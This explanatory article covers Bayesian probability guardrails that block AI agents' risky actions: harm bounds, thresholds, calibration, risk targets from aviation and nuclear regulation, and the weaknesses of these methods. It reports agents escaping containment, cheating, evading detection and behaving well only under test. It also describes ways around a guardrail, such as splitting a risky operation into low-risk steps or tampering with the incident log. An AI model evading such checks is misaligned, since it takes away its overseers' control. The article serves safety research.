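# Estimating very small probabilities of catastrophe with miscalibrated neural networks

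## What does a probability guardrail do, and what must it know?

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages, spending money or operating equipment, often for many steps without a person looking at each one. A probability guardrail checks each action the agent proposes before the agent takes it. A separate model, which takes no actions itself, estimates the probability that the action would lead to a harm that people have specified in advance. If the estimate is above a fixed limit, the guardrail blocks the action. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the probability, especially when the harm would be a catastrophe and the acceptable probability is therefore very small.

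Recent events have made such checks more urgent. In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Yoshua Bengio described incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified.

### The rule and where it comes from

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a possible action and its context and determines whether the action is admissible. They write the harm event as H, an outcome that either happens (H = 1) or does not, and the threshold as C. The guardrail rejects an action when

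P(H = 1 | context, action, data so far) > C,

and the agent chooses among whatever actions remain. In their simulations an episode simply ends if no action remains. A working system needs some safe fallback, such as handing the decision to a person or to a simpler AI with narrower powers.

Developers can test an agent before they release it, but Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* calls such tests spot checks. They can reveal bad behaviour, but a clean result may only mean that the testers missed something or that the AI recognised the test and behaved well until it ended. No one can test every possible input in advance. A guardrail has a smaller task because it only has to judge the action the agent is proposing.

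The design comes from a research programme called guaranteed safe AI, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents as an alternative to relying on tests. The paper compares the programme to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The programme requires a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a formal proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or only an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. A guardrail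 built on a neural network provides the last of these, which is the least demanding. Its world model is a set of weighted hypotheses, its specification is the event H, and its verifier is the comparison with C.

A guardrail model could itself be dangerous if it had goals of its own, because it could bias its estimates to bring about the outcomes it preferred. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities, and that has no persistent goals and no memory from one question to the next. As a guardrail, it would first generate plausible interpretations of a safety rule, because such rules are usually written in ordinary language and are therefore ambiguous. It would then estimate the probability that the proposed action violates at least one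 of these interpretations, and reject the action if that probability is above the threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, since otherwise the agent could easily get around it. They would fine-tune existing language models in the short term and train a new system from scratch in the long term.

Bengio founded LawZero to build the Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero expects the Scientist AI's uses to include guardrails and oversight for AI agents.

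*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the organisation's formal safety case, refines the guardrail by comparing the probability of harm if the system releases an output with the probability if it withholds the output. The guardrail blocks the output if releasing it would increase the probability too much. This avoids blaming an action for harm that would have happened anyway. It also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which is true for most chatbot answers but not for a system that controls a cooling pump, for example.

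### Averaging over theories

Whether an action is harmful depends on how the world works, and the available data rarely settle that. The Bayesian approach is to keep every theory that might be right and give each a weight. A *theory* here is one complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations, including harm. The *prior* is the weight a theory has before any data come in. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests a prior that favours short theories. A theory that takes L bits to write down gets a prior weight proportional to 2^(−L), so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable at the start.

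Data then change the weights by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / [the same product summed over all theories].

The result is the *posterior*, in which weight has shifted from theories that made the observed data improbable to theories that made them probable. Averaging the probability of H under each theory, weighted by the posterior, gives a probability of harm called the *posterior predictive*.

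Suppose an agent proposes to change a setting in the control software of a chemical plant, and only two theories are in play. According to theory A the setting has no connection with the safety valve, and the probability of harm is 0. According to theory B it can disable the valve under some conditions, and the probability of harm is 0.1. The two start with equal weight, and the plant's records are 99 times as probable under A as under B. The posterior is then 99% on A and 1% on B, and the posterior predictive is

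0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

With a threshold of 0.01 the action goes ahead; with a threshold of 0.0001 the guardrail blocks it.

The figure of 0.001 reflects both the danger and uncertainty about which theory is true, so it differs from the probability of harm under either theory. All of it comes from a theory that is probably false. A method that used only the best explanation would choose A and report a risk of zero. Bengio and colleagues see this as a persistent hazard of ordinary training. When several explanations fit the data equally well, the usual objectives don't push a network to spread probability among them, and it can end up confidently wrong about the one that matters.

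Averaging also has a weakness, because if B is true, 0.001 is too low by a factor of a hundred. The harm bounds in the 2024 paper address this by using the estimate from the most alarming theory that is still plausible, instead of the average.

### Why a neural network does the calculation

The calculation is short with two theories, but a realistic guardrail would face an unlimited number of them, and the denominator of Bayes' rule sums over them all. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with wet grass. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to state, but finding the probability of rain given wet grass requires considering every other way the grass could have become wet, including snow, sleet and a sprinkler that nobody mentioned, in all their combinations. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unstated facts. A guardrail could therefore know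 the rules of a world and still be unable to answer questions about it, just as perfect play in Go is still beyond computation even though the rules fit on a page.

An older approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move from one hypothesis to another, visiting each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. These methods can be slow, and they can get stuck near one group of good hypotheses without reaching another. They also have to start again for each new question, which is a drawback for a check that must run before every action.

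*Amortized inference* moves computation to an earlier stage. Developers train a neural network once, on many questions, to output approximate answers directly. Answering each later question then requires only running the network, and developers hope it will also do well on questions unlike those in its training.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are one way to do this for hypotheses. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece, such as a sentence word by word, and is trained to produce each complete object with a probability proportional to a score. If the score is the prior of a theory times the likelihood of the data, the trained network samples theories from the posterior without anyone having to compute the difficult sum. Standard reinforcement learning instead looks for objects with high scores and may settle on a few of them.

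Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, show the difference on a toy task. They asked a language model with six billion parameters for random whole numbers up to 100, all equally likely. The original model produced some numbers far more often than others. Reinforcement learning trained it to give valid numbers but left the skew in place. After GFlowNet training, the distribution was almost flat. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance from the target that is zero for a perfect match, fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. But the target probability of each number was about one in a hundred, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method handles outcomes with a probability of one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had applied these methods to theories about the world only in narrow domains,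 with theories short enough for a small network to write out.

A network can also output the posterior predictive directly, without sampling theories. It takes a context, an action and a harm as input and returns a number between 0 and 1, which a guardrail would compare with C.

### Three probabilities of the same harm

The 2026 safety case uses separate notation for three quantities that could each be called "the probability of harm". The *predictor*, Q, is the trained network, whose output is the number available to the guardrail. The *posterior*, P_n, is the probability that exact Bayesian reasoning would give from a stated prior after n observations. It is the target of training, but nobody can compute it in realistic cases. The *real-world probability*, P*, is the probability of harm under the process that actually generates events.

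In the chemical plant, the posterior P_n is 0.001. The true probability P* is 0.1 if theory B is true and 0 if theory A is true. The posterior is wrong in either case, though no one has made a mistake, because the data were too limited to do better. The network's estimate Q may add a further error. A network that gave theory B a weight of 0.01% instead of 1% would output 0.00001, and one that never learned to consider theory B would output zero. Bengio regards such missing hypotheses as the serious error in this setting. If the network wrongly includes a far-fetched danger, the guardrail is only too cautious. A missing danger is also hard to discover, because hypotheses sampled from the network will not include it.

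More computing power and better training can bring Q closer to P_n without new data. Bengio considers this a main attraction of the approach, since safety would then improve as machines grow more powerful. But these improvements don't narrow the gap between P_n and P*. Closing that gap takes more informative observations or a better prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that P_n can be wrong when the data are insufficient, the prior is bad or the true theory is not among those considered.

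*Calibration* is the usual standard for judging stated probabilities against events. A predictor is calibrated if, among all the events to which it gives probability p, a fraction p happen. Suppose the records at each of 100,000 plants leave odds of 99 to 1 against theory B, and theory B holds at 1,000 of them. If all the plants change the setting, about 100 will suffer harm, which matches the stated probability of one in a thousand. The estimate is calibrated even though it differs, at every plant, from the chance of harm under the theory that is true there.

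Calibration is therefore a property of a whole collection of predictions, and a guardrail can be useless even if its predictor is calibrated. If one proposed action in a thousand is harmful, a predictor that outputs 0.001 for every action is perfectly calibrated, but the guardrail will allow every action if the threshold C is 0.01 and block every action if C is 0.0001. The guardrail also needs estimates that are higher for dangerous actions than for safe ones.

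### Why the order of actions is not enough

A guardrail needs more than a correct ranking of actions by danger, because it compares each action's estimated probability of harm with a fixed threshold, C. Suppose three actions have harm probabilities of one in a hundred, one in ten thousand and one in a million, and C is one in a thousand. The guardrail should block the first. If the predictor's outputs are all too low by a factor of 100, the ranking is still correct, but the guardrail allows all three actions.

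The size of each probability also matters because agents act many times. Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 0.1 probability of a fatal outcome. The probability that at least one action is fatal is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 0.93. At 0.001 per action, the same formula gives about 0.025, even though the actions could be ranked the same way by danger in both cases. In Bengio and colleagues' simulations, even a guardrail that used the true probability of harm failed to prevent frequent deaths when they set the threshold C at 0.1.

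A ranking is enough for some uses. If human reviewers have time to look at one action in a hundred, they only need to know which actions are the most suspicious. A guardrail has no such quota, so it should block every proposed action, even the lowest-ranked, if all of them are too dangerous, and none if all are harmless.

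## How small must the threshold be, and what does an error cost?

Developers can derive the threshold C from a limit on total risk, or by weighing the possible loss against the benefit of the action. For catastrophic harms, both methods give thresholds far smaller than the probabilities in the examples so far.

### Dividing a risk budget

For n independent actions, each with probability p of causing the harm event, the earlier calculation for 25 risky actions becomes

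1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is close to np as long as np is small. For a thousand actions at one in a million each, the formula gives 0.0009995 and the product gives 0.001.

Suppose a developer will tolerate one catastrophe in 100 years, and its agents take a million actions a day. They will take about 36.5 billion actions in that time, so the average risk per action can be at most 1 in 36.5 billion, or about 2.7 × 10^-11.

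This budget allows one catastrophe per century on average. Because np equals 1, the approximation no longer holds, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. A developer who wants a 99% chance of having none needs an average risk about a hundred times lower, near 2.8 × 10^-13. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same arithmetic to chatbots. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the model gives one harmful answer a day on average.

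The average number of catastrophes is np even if the actions are not independent, but dependence can mean that either many catastrophes happen or none do. In the chemical plant example, changing the setting is dangerous only if theory B is true, so an agent that makes the same kind of change a million times will cause many accidents if theory B is true and no harm if theory A is true.

### Weighing the loss against the benefit

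Let B be the benefit of an action and L the loss if it causes the harm event. Allowing the action is worth B − pL on average, so the guardrail should block it when pL is greater than B. The threshold is therefore

C = B / L.

For an action worth $100 that might cause a loss of $10 billion, C is 10^-8, or one in a hundred million.

That is 365 times as high as the average allowed by the risk budget. If agents took a million actions a day, all at this threshold, they would cause a $10 billion catastrophe every 100 days on average. They would also produce $10 billion of benefits in those 100 days, so costs and benefits would be equal under this rule. Most people would presumably reject that trade, especially if the losses fell on people who got none of the benefits.

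C also depends heavily on the loss, L. If L is $10 trillion, C falls to 10^-11, and harms such as human extinction have no agreed value. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly.

B is the value lost by blocking an action, which may be less than the action's full value. If a person can reliably check a blocked action for $5 and then let it proceed, a false alarm costs $5 instead of $100, and C falls to 5 × 10^-10, so the threshold can be stricter.

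### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known target of this kind, which comes from a risk budget, is the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for catastrophic failure conditions in aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance for aircraft makers, sets the acceptable probability on the order of 10^-9 or less per flight hour. The limit rises to 10^-7 for failures that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and to 10^-5 for those that could cause physical distress and possibly injuries.

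British regulators derived the 10^-9 limit for Concorde and later airliners. In the 1960s they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused roughly 10% of them, so they set a combined limit of 10^-7 per hour for those systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each 10^-9 per hour.

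US nuclear regulators based their safety goals on the risk to people who live near a plant. Hossein Nourbakhsh traces the history in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety. Under the Commission's 1986 policy, a neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, with a similar limit for cancer. These goals are hard to apply to individual plants, so the Commission's staff use limits on events at the plant itself: 10^-4 per reactor-year for core damage and 10^-5 for a large early release of radioactivity.

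The Commission also proposed a limit of 10^-6 per reactor-year for any "large release". Its staff spent years looking for a practical definition of that term and gave up in 1993. A guardrail that limits the probability of H has the same problem, because the limit means little until someone defines H.

Engineers in both industries reach these small numbers by combining larger ones. The FAA rarely accepts that a single failure is improbable enough, so a catastrophe must normally require several failures at once. If two independent failures each have a probability of about 3 × 10^-5 per hour, the probability of both is roughly 10^-9. Engineers can gather evidence about each failure separately, although they must also show that the two are independent. A neural network that outputs only 10^-9 gives them no intermediate numbers to check, and ordinary tests can rarely demonstrate a rate that low.

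Neither regulator relies on the number alone. The FAA does not accept a calculated 10^-9 if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and the Commission did not intend its safety goals to be the sole basis for licensing a plant. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators use two limits, treating a risk of death above 10^-4 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 10^-6 as broadly acceptable. A guardrail could also have two limits and send actions with an estimated risk between them to a person.

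These targets also use fixed units of exposure, an hour of flight or a year of operation, but an agent's actions vary in size. If an agent divides a risky operation into ten steps, each with a tenth of the risk, every step may pass a threshold that the whole operation would fail. A developer can avoid this by also limiting the total risk of a task or a day's work.

### Why the ratio matters

Suppose a predictor's estimate is wrong by 0.001. If the real-world probability of harm is 0.3, the estimate is 0.299 or 0.301, and almost no decision would change. But if the threshold C is 10^-6, the same error can be disastrous. An action with a 0.001 real-world probability of harm gets an estimate of zero and goes ahead, although its risk is a thousand times the threshold. The same error in the other direction blocks an action that carries no risk.

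Near a small threshold, the useful measure is therefore relative error, the ratio of the estimate to the true value. The FAA states its tolerance as a ratio: the calculated probability of a catastrophic failure can be up to three times the limit and still count as "on the order of" 10^-9. In absolute terms, that allows an excess of two in a billion. A predictor with an average absolute error of one in a million would be excellent for weather forecasts but useless for enforcing such a limit.

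### What a tenfold error does

How much a relative error matters depends on how many actions lie near the threshold. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions a day, and 900,000 of them have a real-world probability of harm of 3 × 10^-11. With each tenfold increase in risk, the number of actions falls by a factor of ten, so there are 90,000 at 3 × 10^-10, 9,000 at 3 × 10^-9, 900 at 3 × 10^-8, and so on up to a single action at 3 × 10^-5. The threshold is 10^-8, from the cost calculation above.

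| Predictor's estimates | Actions blocked per day | Blocked although below C | Average time between catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 0 | 34 years |
| Ten times too low | 100 | 0 | 25 years |
| Ten times too high | 10,000 | 9,000 | 51 years |

With no guardrail, the average time to a catastrophe would be 14 years. The underestimate lets through 900 extra actions a day and raises the accepted risk by a third. The overestimate cuts the accepted risk by a third but blocks 9,000 actions a day that were worth taking. If each action is worth $100 and a catastrophe costs $10 billion, the expected net cost is $180,000 a day for the underestimate and $630,000 a day for the overestimate.

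So in this example the overcautious predictor is worse. That changes if more actions lie just above the threshold. Suppose the agent also proposes 90,000 actions a day at 3 × 10^-8. A correct predictor blocks them all, and the average time between catastrophes stays at 34 years, but if the predictor's estimates are ten times too low, it allows them all and the average falls to about one year. A developer who doesn't know how the risks of an agent's actions are distributed therefore can't tell how much damage a tenfold error will do.

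With the same distribution, C can be higher than the average risk in the budget. To hold the original agent to one catastrophe a century, a developer could set C at 10^-10. The guardrail would then allow only the 900,000 safest actions, which together cause a catastrophe about once every 101 years. A threshold at the budget's average of 2.7 × 10^-11 would block everything, because even the safest actions are slightly riskier than that. But with C at 10^-10, overestimating the risks tenfold would also block every action, and the operator would probably turn the guardrail off or raise the threshold. Underestimating them tenfold would double the accepted risk.

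### Numbers in AI policy

AI developers' safety policies contain little like these targets. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the policies of twelve companies and found that none expressed risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Several companies do quantify severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach risk acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned AI.

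Most companies instead use capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, without estimating the likelihood of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that such thresholds imply a tolerance for risk without stating it.

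xAI did publish numerical criteria in August 2025, in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). To be deployed, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes both criteria and calls them "near-meaningless". Whatever their merit, they limit how often a model produces certain outputs on a test, which is different from the probability that an action causes harm.

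The 2026 policies have not filled the gap. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to estimating each risk's probability and severity and applying acceptance criteria with a safety margin, but gives no number for those criteria. xAI also says that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a risk threshold has been passed.

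The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to aviation's approach. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and compare the estimates with measurable risk tiers. But the developers define those tiers themselves.

None of these policies sets an acceptable probability of harm for a single action. They mainly cover whether a company should develop or release a model at all. Research on guardrails doesn't give a number either. Bengio and colleagues refer only to "some acceptable level" of risk. A developer could start from a definition of severe harm like OpenAI's, choose an acceptable yearly probability of such harm, and divide it by the number of actions its agents take in a year. With a yearly probability of one in a thousand and a billion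 actions a year, the average risk per action could be no more than 10^-12.

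## How do Bayesian harm bounds work, and what do they assume?

A developer with a threshold of 10^-8 or less would want an estimate that is very unlikely to be lower than the real-world probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove upper bounds of this kind in their paper on the Bayesian oracle (posted in 2024 and published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025). The paper assumes access to the oracle, which is a source of exact posteriors. In a forum post introducing the work, one co-author agreed that obtaining the oracle is probably the hard part. He described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs", which is less than a formal proof of safety.

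### What the average hides

In the chemical plant example, averaging understates the risk a hundredfold if theory B is true, and the error can be much larger. The true theory contributes its harm probability times its posterior weight to the average. If that weight is 10^-5 and every other theory predicts no harm, an action with a true harm probability of 0.001 gets an estimate of 10^-8. In general, the average can be too low by a factor of up to one over the true theory's weight.

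The paper's main bounds avoid this dilution by using the weights only to choose a theory, whose harm probability then counts in full.

### Independent observations

The simplest bound, Proposition 3.3, applies when each observation comes independently from the same distribution, no two theories make identical predictions, and the true theory has some prior weight. The estimate is the harm probability under whichever theory has the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. At the plant, the products are 0 for A and 0.001 for B, so the estimate is B's harm probability, 0.1. According to the proposition, once there are enough data, this estimate is never below the real-world probability of harm.

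The proof starts from a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob, which implies that the true theory's weight approaches 1 under these conditions. From some point on, the true theory therefore outweighs every other theory. If the rule then picks a different theory, that theory's product is at least as high as the true theory's. Its weight is smaller, so its harm probability must be at least as high as the true theory's.

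The proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough. Suppose B is true, but the harm probability under A is 0.005 instead of 0. The products are then 0.00495 for A and 0.001 for B, so the rule picks A and reports 0.005, a twentieth of the true probability. Once the guarantee applies, the most probable theory is the true one, so a guardrail could use that theory directly. Before then, the rule's harm estimate is at least never lower than the most probable theory's.

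### Observations that depend on the agent

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its observations aren't independent, and the true theory may never get the most weight. For example, two theories might differ only in their predictions about the first observation, in which case their relative weights never change after it.

Proposition 4.2 gives a weaker guarantee. If the true theory has prior weight w and the developer chooses a failure rate δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δw, no matter how much data arrives.

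The proof follows the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight, which grows as the theory loses support. By Bayes' rule, each observation changes it as follows:

new reciprocal = old reciprocal × (probability of the observation averaged over all theories) / (its probability under the true theory).

The expected value is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability under the true theory. The true theory's probabilities cancel, leaving the averaged probabilities, which sum to at most 1. The reciprocal is therefore not expected to increase, which makes it a *supermartingale*.

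Suppose theory B is true at the plant and has a weight of 1%, the reciprocal of which is 100. An inspection finds a fault with probability 0.5 under B and 0.1 under A. Finding a fault raises B's weight to about 4.8% (reciprocal 20.8), and finding none lowers it to about 0.56% (reciprocal 179.2). Both results are equally likely under B, so the average reciprocal after the inspection is 100, the same as before it.

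The last step of the argument uses an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. If a quantity is never negative and is not expected to rise, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues compare such a quantity to a share price. If a share with no expected gain had more than a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying it and selling at that price. Applied to the inverse of the true theory's weight, the inequality means there is at most a 1% chance that the weight ever falls to a hundredth of its prior.

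They also show that this limit can't be improved in general. Suppose the true theory starts with a small weight and has only one rival. A particular first observation has a 1% probability under the true theory and is certain under the rival. There is then a 1% chance that this observation occurs and the true theory loses almost 99% of its weight. If the two theories agree on everything afterwards, it never regains that weight.

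Proposition 4.3 turns this into a bound on harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and in every context,

real-world probability of H ≤ (highest product of posterior weight and harm probability) / (δw).

The true theory is one of the theories in the comparison, and its weight is at least δw. Its harm probability is therefore at most its product divided by δw, and so at most the highest product divided by δw. But if w is 2^-50 and δ is 1%, δw is only about 9 × 10^-18. The plant's highest product of 0.001 then gives a bound of about 10^14, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. A bound below 10^-8 would require a highest product below 9 × 10^-26.

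### The plausibility cut-off

Proposition 4.5 gives a much stronger bound by discarding theories with too little support. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The *plausibility cut-off*, α, is a chosen number between 0 and 1. The guardrail takes the highest harm probability among the remaining theories and blocks the action if that probability exceeds C.

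At the plant, theory B has 1% of the weight. If α is 0.005, both theories count and the estimate is 0.1. If α is 0.05, only theory A counts, so the estimate is zero and the guardrail detects no danger.

By Proposition 4.4, if α is less than δw, the true theory counts at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The combined weight in the definition can't exceed 1, so any theory with a weight of at least α counts, and by Proposition 4.2 the true theory's weight stays above α with that probability. The harm bound follows because, when the true theory counts, the highest harm probability among the theories that count is at least the true theory's own. The failure probability of at most δ covers the whole sequence of observations, so it doesn't grow as the agent takes more actions.

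### Can a network resolve weights that small?

For a prior weight of 2^-50 and a 1% failure rate, the calculation is

α < 0.01 × 2^-50 ≈ 9 × 10^-18.

Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, 2^-50 corresponds to a theory only 50 bits long, about six characters of ordinary text. Longer theories need a far smaller cut-off:

| Length of the true theory | α for a 1% failure rate | α for a failure rate of one in a million |
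|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 9.5 × 10^-9 | 9.5 × 10^-13 |
| 50 bits | 8.9 × 10^-18 | 8.9 × 10^-22 |
| 1,000 bits | 9.3 × 10^-304 | 9.3 × 10^-308 |

The last column matters because the bound gives no guarantee when it fails. A bound with a 1% failure rate therefore can't assure a developer that the risk of catastrophe over a whole deployment is below one in a million.

No one knows the length of the true theory either. The cut-off rule comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), in which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda used it for an AI that learns to imitate a person. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true theory's prior weight, but say they can't give general guidance on estimating that weight.

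They suggest making the problem easier by collecting some data first and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. If those data raised the true theory's weight to 10%, any α below 0.001 would give a 1% failure rate from then on. The method works when rival theories make wrong predictions about the early data. Rivals that differ from the true theory only about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet would fit those data equally well, so the data would not change their weights relative to it.

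A neural network can easily store a number like 9 × 10^-18, since it can work with logarithms, but learning that number is much harder. If a network samples theories in proportion to their weights, it draws a theory with that weight about once in 10^17 samples, which takes about 3,600 years at a million samples a second. A network could also omit the theory entirely and still match the exact posterior to within 9 × 10^-18 on the probability of every event. No ordinary measure of training error would detect a difference that small.

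The omission hardly affects the average, but it can invalidate the bound. If the missing theory is the only one that predicts harm, the highest harm probability falls from, say, 0.1 to zero. Conversely, a network that mistakenly gives a weight of 10^-16 to an absurd theory of disaster can block a harmless action, although the same error would add at most 10^-16 to the average. The cautious bound is therefore far more sensitive than the average to errors in the smallest weights, which are the hardest part of a learned posterior to check.

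Even if the posterior weights were known exactly, finding the most alarming theory would require a large search. If the leading theory has half the posterior weight, up to almost 8 × 10^16 theories could qualify at this cut-off. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and leave efficient search as an open problem.

They also list approximation error as an open problem, asking how to correct conservatively for dangerous mistakes by the learned predictor, including loopholes that an agent might learn to exploit. The propositions don't account for such mistakes. If the network misjudges the true theory's weight and so drops it from the set, the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold with probability 1 − δ.

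### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose rewards are unknown. Their bandit has ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, which deliberately imitates cases where seeking reward conflicts with safety.

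Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have equal prior weight. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the agent prefers arms that it expects to give high rewards. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Two used the bounds in Propositions 3.3 and 4.5, one used the posterior predictive, and one had access to the true theory and used its harm probability.

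With a small threshold C, the posterior predictive guardrail prevented every death. With a larger C, it allowed frequent deaths, and the agent generally earned less reward than it did under the cheating guardrail. The Proposition 4.5 guardrail's results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, few theories entered the bound, so the guardrail rarely rejected an action and deaths were frequent. The extra risk brought more reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the agent often died too early to collect it. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, even at larger values of C, and both deaths and rewards were low. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was similarly cautious, although that proposition assumes independent observations and the bandit's observations aren't independent.

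For intermediate values of α, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail performed much like the posterior predictive. It sometimes had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes fewer deaths and more reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show a consistent advantage over averaging.

A second test measured how often the Proposition 4.5 estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The agent chose arms at random, with no rejections or deaths. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the proposition guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% only when α is below about 10^-5, and it guarantees nothing when α is above about 10^-3. Even at larger values of α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the proposition required. But when the true harm probability was 0.5, the guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. The overestimates came from less dangerous actions, so a developer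 who looked only at the overall rate would have missed the failures on the actions that most needed blocking.

All these results came from exact posteriors, which are easy to compute for 1,024 theories. Bengio calls the simulations toy settings. They test the decision rules, but not whether a network could learn the posterior weights those rules need.

### Too much caution

The guardrail that rejected almost everything illustrates a general problem. Any theory that fits the data can be given an extra clause saying that the proposed action, never tried before, causes a disaster. The new theory fits the data equally well, and its prior weight is lower only because it is longer. With α at 9 × 10^-18 and most of the weight on the original theory, the clause can be 55 bits long, or about seven characters of text, and the new theory will still count. More data of the same kind won't rule out the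 new theory, because it makes the same predictions as the original until someone takes the action.

Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether it is possible to limit how much such theories hamper the agent. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The agent in that paper plans for the worst case among its most probable theories and sometimes lets a mentor choose its action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

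A simulation by Cohen and colleagues suggests that a very small α can be practical when the AI can ask a human for help. Their AI learned to choose restaurants for three clients who would leave if the recommendations didn't match their tastes. It had about half a million theories of how a human travel agent would choose, and α was 10^-14. When plausible theories disagreed, the AI was more likely to ask the human. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. But each answer showed the AI what the human would do in a situation that kept recurring, whereas a human can't safely demonstrate whether an untried action causes a catastrophe.

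### Tampering with the record of harm

A small cut-off helps when the data can't distinguish between two theories. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory in which H means that harm has occurred and another in which H means that someone has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, both theories fit equally well, so their relative weights don't change. If the records become false, the wrong theory fits the data better, because the data consist of the records.

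Suppose an agent proposes to disable a plant's incident log, and the "recorded harm" theory has 99% of the weight. Under that theory the action is harmless, since an empty log records no harm. If the other theory counts tampering as harmful in itself, the probability of harm under it is 1. The weighted average is 0.01, but the cautious estimate is 1 as long as both theories are included. The guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper. If an attempt succeeds, the false records start to reduce the weight of the theory that the guardrail relies on to block the next one.

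### If the true theory is missing

All of these results assume that the true theory is in the set and has positive prior weight. An obvious objection is that such a guarantee holds only if its designers have already thought of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues use a coin example to show that the assumption is necessary for the posterior to converge, even with independent observations.

In one version, the set contains two equally weighted theories, one that the coin lands heads 90% of the time and one that it lands heads 10% of the time. The coin is actually fair, but that theory has no prior weight. The posterior then swings between the two wrong theories forever. Whenever there have been ten more tails than heads, the posterior favours the 10% theory by 9^10 to one, or about 3.5 billion to one. If heads is the harm event and α is 10^-9, the 90% theory is then excluded. The guardrail's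 maximum risk is 0.1, although the real probability is 0.5.

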